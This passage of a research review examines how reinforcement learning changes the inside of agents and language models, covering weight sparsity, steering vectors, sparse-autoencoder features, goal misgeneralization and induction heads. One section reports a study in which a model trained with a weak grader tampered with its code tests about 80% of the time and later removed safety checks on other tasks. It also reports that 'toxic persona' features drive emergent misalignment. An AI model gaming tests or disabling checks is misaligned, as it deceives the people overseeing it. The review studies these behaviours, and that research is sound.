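Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a category in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were in nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only those weights, the resulting models did at least as well on average. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

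The weights that changed in these results may not be the whole circuit for the new skill, because many other weights may also have changed by amounts too small to register. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, note that models usually compute with a number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. At a typical learning rate, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. In their experiments, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. They also cite a finding that most weights no longer keep the same value when training uses a more precise format throughout.

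Rounding could also explain part of the overlap between seeds, because smaller changes survive rounding in weights closer to zero, whichever direction a run pushes them. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning pointed in nearly unrelated directions at each layer.

Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Using a measure designed for the rounded format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write, so reward may not be the reason for the difference. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO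 on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

The best evidence against treating the changed weights as a circuit comes from an experiment that trained randomly chosen weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose 1% of a model's weights at random and trained only those, freezing the rest. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on math problems and a sorting task. Nearly all of the 20 random selections matched or beat full training, although any two had only about 1% of their weights in common. Performance fell sharply when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer. The sparse runs also needed a learning rate at least 100 times higher than full training and collapsed more often.

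Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that only a few directions of change matter to the policy at each step, and that each direction involves many weights, so a large enough random sample of them can push the policy in any of these directions. The 20 selections may all have adjusted the same computation, but nobody could have located it from a list of the changed weights. Similarly, the parameters that the researcher copied into the *Craftax* agent were enough to produce a new behavior, but others might have worked too.

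### A gain from one word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the whole model and used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer, which made the change small enough to interpret. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six sets of math problems. At most layers, a single vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from training all the weights.

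In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favored word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

The vector at the second-to-last layer also favored words that continue a calculation. Most of its effect went through the last layer's feed-forward step, with little change in attention patterns. Vectors trained on one model often, but not always, worked in a closely related model. Those from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors, but those from the 7-billion-parameter math model made the matching instruction-tuned model worse.

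The "To" experiment is clear causal evidence that the original model could already solve many of these problems and needed only to start its answers differently. It doesn't show that full training works the same way. A fixed vector can shift activations but can't add a new computation, so this method would miss any circuit that full training builds.

### Activity across the whole network

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated how much each connection between a model's components matters. For a component with output O that feeds into a later activation H, they approximated the effect of removing the connection as

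$$\Delta L \approx -\nabla_H L \cdot O$$

Here L measures how improbable the model finds its own answer. The formula scores every connection at once, without ablating them one by one.

The researchers compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on three sets of math problems. In the three pairs trained with PPO or GRPO, the average score usually rose and the scores were spread more evenly across connections. On one set, for example, the average rose by 20% in a Mistral model trained with PPO. It hardly changed in a Qwen2.5 model trained with DPO. Most exceptions came when the researchers scored only the first few words of each answer.

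Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because PPO and GRPO train on answers the model has just written, while DPO trains on a mostly fixed set. The comparison includes only one DPO pair, so the difference could also come from the model family or its data. The averages also don't identify any circuit, and they might change if the model writes its answers differently but reasons the same way.

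### Following features through training

Sparse autoencoders, which the Heist study also used, give a more readable picture of what changes. Each is a small second network that turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of features z and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

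TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a line break. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers can use this direction as a steering vector.

Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run, then measured how each feature's average activation changed. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 600 steps on math. The autoencoder turned 1,536 activations into 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

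Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols around formulas. Features for the things and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The reward required a correct answer in a particular format, such as inside a pair of answer tags. To separate reasoning from formatting, the researchers graded the answers with and without the format requirement. They also steered the original model along the directions of the strengthened features.

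| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the rewarded improvement came from using the wrapper. Steering reproduced all of the improvement in this test, although the figure in the paper's abstract is about 80%. The gain in correct answers, regardless of format, was smaller than the margin of error.

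Training for another 2,000 steps did more, and the model then gave a correct answer in some format 40.8% of the time. The researchers also found a set of features that mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only 6 points of the 34-point gain from training. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the original's, so the model had partly learned to sustain a computation.

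Du and colleagues took 29 problems that another Qwen model got right only after training and tested whether that model could already solve them before training. It solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. In a separate test, showing an untrained model a few worked examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 set, examples closed only about a third of the gap between the untrained and trained models. Selection therefore accounts for most of the gain on easy problems but less on hard ones.

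These methods could still miss new circuits. The autoencoder left about half of the variation in activations unexplained, and new features might be in that half. The researchers designed a synthetic benchmark to test whether training can create features, but reported no results from it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO on tic-tac-toe changed which features dominated in small models without adding information about the game. Its measurements stopped at the end of the prompt, so they would miss anything the model computes while writing its reasoning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared changes in features with ordinary variation between runs. It detected a consistent change after supervised fine-tuning but not after GRPO.

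### Cheating on tests and wider misconduct

Reward can also change how a model behaves on tasks it didn't train on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had been trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. One copy had a weak grader that didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, that copy was cheating about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

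The researchers then tested both copies on other tasks. The cheating copy was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Both tendencies grew during training. The cheating copy did not make up more facts than the other copy about events it couldn't know of, and it showed no open malice on the study's main test.

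This is good evidence that a flaw in a reward can spread to other behavior, because the copies trained on the same problems for the same number of steps. The copy may have learned to seek whatever a grader rewards, or only a general habit of cutting corners. The tests don't distinguish these, so they don't identify a learned goal. Cheating can also stay confined to the training problems. In one run that Du and colleagues studied, the model learned to answer its training problems with just an answer tag and no reasoning, but it still wrote normal solutions to new problems.

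### Personas from pretraining

The same OpenAI study looked for the cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Most of its experiments used supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o models trained to imitate 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on topics such as car maintenance then recommended crimes to users who needed money.

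Reinforcement learning also made o3-mini broadly misaligned when researchers trained it with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a worked example, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data.

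The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside the supervised GPT-4o models. One feature that became more active normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely but also makes the model behave like that character elsewhere.

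The steering results are strong causal evidence for the supervised models, but the evidence for reinforcement learning is indirect because the researchers didn't examine o3-mini's activations. They did read its written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but that model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

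*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models after fine-tuning on misaligned data. It linked these features to pretraining documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the personas come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that removing the documents would prevent the effect.

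### A language model in a grid

Unlike the cheese-seeking mouse, which had to learn its target from reward, a language model can be given its target in a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model chose its moves well on open grids, but in full mazes only about two-thirds of its moves were optimal.

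The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network identified about 70–75% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their real positions. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the maps became less accurate, but accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

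On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers suggest that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some matches would occur by chance, since a wrong move on one grid can easily be right on a slightly different one. The causal evidence is also weak. Patching activations affected the model's moves only when applied to all layers at once, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map that the probes recovered.

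When a grid contained a key but no door to open, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also gathered keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do so in games where keys opened chests. Arghal and colleagues studied only one finished model, so their results can't show whether its attraction to keys came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

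### Forecasting a new training run

A developer can test an untrained model's abilities by sampling many answers or adding worked examples to its prompts. If the model sometimes succeeds, a short run of reinforcement learning will probably make it succeed more often. The 29 math problems don't show how reliable this forecast is, because Du and colleagues chose problems that training had already fixed. A fair test would start with all the problems the untrained model solves occasionally and count how many it solves consistently after training.

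If the reward depends on format, the format will probably improve first. Du and colleagues found that the most strengthened features were of similar kinds in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The exact features are harder to predict, because changes across features had an average correlation of only 0.42 between training algorithms. These findings may not carry over to longer runs, since the main run lasted only 600 steps, compared with about 8,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

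The comparison of graders gives us reason to expect that a coding model that learns to cheat will become more deceptive elsewhere, but we can't predict from it how much more deceptive or in which situations. Earlier training may change the result, as first-stage values did in the maze agents.

Persona features come closest to an early warning of a change in character. In supervised fine-tuning, activation of the toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But this measurement requires some training first, so it can't predict the outcome of a run from its data alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. These directions don't show how much bad data it takes to change behavior. In the OpenAI experiments,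 mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure.

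## What the cases share and where they differ

The table applies the five tests to each group of agents.

| Case | Mechanism described | Intervention inside the network | Several seeds | Formation followed through training | Outcome predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Partly: object features | Yes, for hazards | Ten for behavior, two per setting for features | No | No |
| Cheese maze | Partly: location channels | Yes, with partial control | No, for the channels | No | Loosely, by forum readers |
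| Sokoban | Yes, most of the planning algorithm | Yes | Five networks, four of them in less detail | Partly | Time spent waiting, but no goal |
| Chess | Partly: look-ahead | Yes | Two runs for AlphaZero's concepts | AlphaZero's concepts | No |
| Go and Hex | Partly: one input to reading ladders | For ladders only | Several Go programs share a flaw | Ladder skill, Hex concepts | No |
| World-model probes | Partly: maps, rules in value estimates | Memory transplants | One seed in Crafter | Crafter's critic | By theorem, for very general agents |
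| Object preferences | No | No | One per training history | No | Largely: choices of two-stage agents |
| Corner gridworld | No | No | 14 to 25 per setting | Yes: behavior and complexity | Partly: stages of rising complexity, benefit of selecting levels by regret |
| Language models | Partly: features, steering vectors | Yes | Few | Features in one run | No |

No case passes all five tests. Sokoban comes closest, but the successful prediction there was about how agents gain time for computation, not about their goals.

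### Detailed circuits or varied training

The studies that trace circuits in networks trained on mazes, Sokoban and chess mostly examine one or a few networks, while those that vary training and predict the outcome examine behavior or complexity rather than circuits. One reason is that tracing circuits takes more work. Taufeeque and colleagues had to interpret 96 channels to understand one network, whereas Brown and Young could test 298 agents automatically by recording which object each one reached first.

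A circuit found in a single network can't show which aspect of training produced it, because nothing about the training varied. Conversely, a model that predicts choices from training history doesn't show what the network computes. Brown and Young's model fits the data about as well with eight latent variables as with ten, so a good fit doesn't show that each variable corresponds to one feature of the objects, let alone to a circuit.

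The automatic labels from the Sokoban work could connect the two approaches. Taufeeque and colleagues used them to find path channels in four more networks. Researchers could train many Sokoban agents with different rewards or levels, label the channels in all of them, and test whether they can forecast the results for new agents.

### Layout, search and pretraining

Differences in architecture, search and pretraining could all explain why the agents' internals look so different. Most of the evidence is weak because the agents differ in several of these ways at once.

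Bush and colleagues also found plans in a 24-block convolutional Sokoban network without memory, which provides the best evidence about architecture. Probes for box movements were most accurate at about block 10, and probes for the agent's own steps were most accurate at about block 16, which suggests that the network computes the box movements first.

In the Pac-Man experiment, which kept the original architecture, probes decoded little of the agent's whole future route but succeeded in decoding its next 16 steps. The decoded routes often led to a nearby target, such as a pill that lets the agent eat ghosts. These preliminary results suggest that the game affects how far ahead a network plans and that the architecture affects where in the network the plan appears.

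All these networks kept the layout of the board. The blind navigators had no such layout, but their memory still contained rough maps, which researchers needed a trained decoder to draw. A board-like layout may therefore better explain why some agents are easy to read than why they form maps or plans. The layout also affects which agents researchers study, since a channel that follows the cheese is easy to spot by eye.

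The Sokoban agents learned to plan without search during training, so look-ahead does not require it. Training with search does help explain which mistakes remain, because search finds nearly all of Leela's forgotten moves but often repeats KataGo's misjudgment of cyclic groups.

The cheese-seeking mouse's goal came entirely from reinforcement learning, but a language model's goals may have begun in pretraining, so an explanation of them may have to start there. Predicting those goals from the reward alone would be like predicting the preferences of one of Brown and Young's two-stage agents from the second stage alone. Their memoryless model did this, and its predictions were poor.

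### Three accounts of a learned goal

When several goals earn nearly the same reward in training, something else must determine which one the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* deliberately leaves open what that is and proves only which goals can survive training. Shard theory, Brown and Young's model and the free energy formula each offer an answer.

According to shard theory, the situation determines which of several competing computations prevails. Mini and colleagues describe their mouse's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. This account allows an agent to want different things in different places, as the mouse seems to. Its main weakness is that it doesn't quantify how strong each computation will be after a given course of training, so it can fit many outcomes.

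Brown and Young's model gives each object a numerical value based on feature salience and training history, but that value is the same everywhere in the maze. The researchers tested their agents in randomly generated mazes, where any effect of location would mostly average out.

The free energy formula weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with what they regard as the standard view, in which training gradually refines a policy and any shortfall comes from poor optimization or too little computation. In their view, a simpler policy may keep training from reaching the optimal one at a given amount of data.

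They extend the argument to language models. A reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, might learn to favor longer answers because length is simpler to judge than quality. They also suggest that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, if that is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each. They did not test either idea, and both depend on how complex the alternatives are, which nobody has measured.

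These accounts are partly compatible. A computation of the kind shard theory describes could become strong because it detects a salient feature, and a salient feature might be one that a network can detect with a simple circuit. To compare the accounts, researchers need an experiment for which the accounts predict different results.

### An experiment to separate them

Suppose researchers train agents to reach red crosses, which are always in the right half of a maze, and blue crosses, which are always in the left half. Half of the agents train on red crosses first and the others on blue crosses first, for the same number of episodes. Each agent then chooses between a red ring and a blue ring at equal walking distances. In some test mazes both rings are on the right, and in others both are on the left.

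| Account | Effect of swapping the training order | Effect of moving both rings to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Possible, but of unknown size | Red favored on the right, blue on the left |
| Brown and Young's model | The first color is favored | None |
| Free energy formula | None | Unknown without estimates of complexity |

Brown and Young's fitted saliencies for red and blue are nearly equal. But if we ignore the effects of one feature on another and start all values at zero, their projection formula gives the first color almost three times the value of the second, because the shared cross shape blocks learning about the new color.

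The free energy formula implies that training order doesn't matter, because it estimates regret by averaging over all episodes, whenever they occurred. Agents trained in different orders will collect different episodes, but the formula corrects for this.

Brown and Young have already found strong effects of training order when goals share a feature, which counts against a literal reading of the formula. However, they used only one seed per training history, and the formula describes an ideal learner, not gradient descent. Longer training would be a fairer test. In Brown and Young's model, red keeps its value no matter how long the agent trains on blue crosses. If gradient descent slowly moves towards simpler policies, the effect of order might fade.

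The effect of location would be the newer result. If both order and location mattered, Brown and Young's model would need features for places as well as objects. It would then become a numerical version of shard theory with falsifiable predictions.

### The case for studying training

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research mostly describes finished models and neglects why their structures arise. They propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, intervening when training is going wrong, and designing training that reliably gives the desired result. They add that prediction alone is not enough, since a curve fitted to past runs may predict well without explaining anything. This criticism applies to Brown and Young's saliency matrix.

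In one of their examples, some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, so they seemed like a promising way to explain these networks. Later work found that such neurons can harm performance and are left over from early training. A researcher who saw only the final network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it works.

The main success is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as the model gets better at learning from its prompt. Later studies complicated this link by finding that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized the task.

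Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when the heads appear:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Here N is the number of tokens the model has trained on, B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 407 million for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, about 780 compared with 2,800.

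Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this correlation is built in, because the number of tokens is by definition the number of updates multiplied by B and C. The formula also held when the researchers repeated six settings with two more seeds.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow the heads' emergence. This agrees with the formula if training is measured in tokens, because doubling the sequence length in the formula raises the number of tokens needed by about 30%. It disagrees if training is measured in updates, because the number of updates needed falls by about a third.

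The formula predicts when a familiar circuit will form, but predicting a goal means determining which of several possible circuits will form. Another experiment by Aoyama and colleagues comes closer to this by testing whether the training data affects which models form a circuit. They varied the share of training passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and when only 30% of passages contained such pairs, the heads did not form at all. But these models were trained without reward, and the experiment did not include a case where two different circuits would perform equally well.

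### Must description come first?

One could reply to Biderman and colleagues that researchers must describe a mechanism before they can explain its origin. The work on induction heads supports this. To detect the heads at each checkpoint, Aoyama and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head, when reading a token in the second copy, attended to the token that came after it in the first copy. They could not have designed this measurement without knowing what an induction head does. Similarly, Taufeeque and colleagues could tell when the winner-takes-all mechanism in Sokoban formed only because they knew which weights to follow.

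In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine description and explanation. They argue for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts overall properties of training, hidden representations and performance from first principles. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. In their view, interpretability research identifies well-defined phenomena for the theory to explain, and induction heads have already prompted theoretical work of this kind. The theory could in turn clarify when common assumptions in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations.

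They also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and describing a learned goal as "go to the cheese" is a claim about meaning. They expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, which may include most of the agents whose circuits researchers know best. They think singular learning theory, which Elliott and colleagues use, shares the aim of learning mechanics, but they list as an open problem whether networks minimize some measure of complexity and, if so, which one.

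Both papers address the objection that AI systems will soon do this research themselves. Biderman and colleagues reply that if the research process becomes a black box, people will get better models without being able to predict how they fail. Simon and colleagues argue that human oversight will require a theory people can understand. Biderman and colleagues also accept that developers need quick fixes for harmful behavior now, but argue that many failures recur because developers patch models without learning the cause.

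The reply about description is right for circuits, but not for every kind of prediction. Brown and Young predicted choices, and Elliott and colleagues predicted stages of complexity, without describing any circuit. Researchers can also study how a circuit forms before they have described it completely. They know enough about the cheese-tracking channels to measure how well a network's channels follow the cheese. They could retrain the maze agent with several seeds and take this measurement at checkpoints throughout training. They could then vary the size of the region where the cheese appears and try to predict when the channels form and how strongly they affect the mouse's choice.
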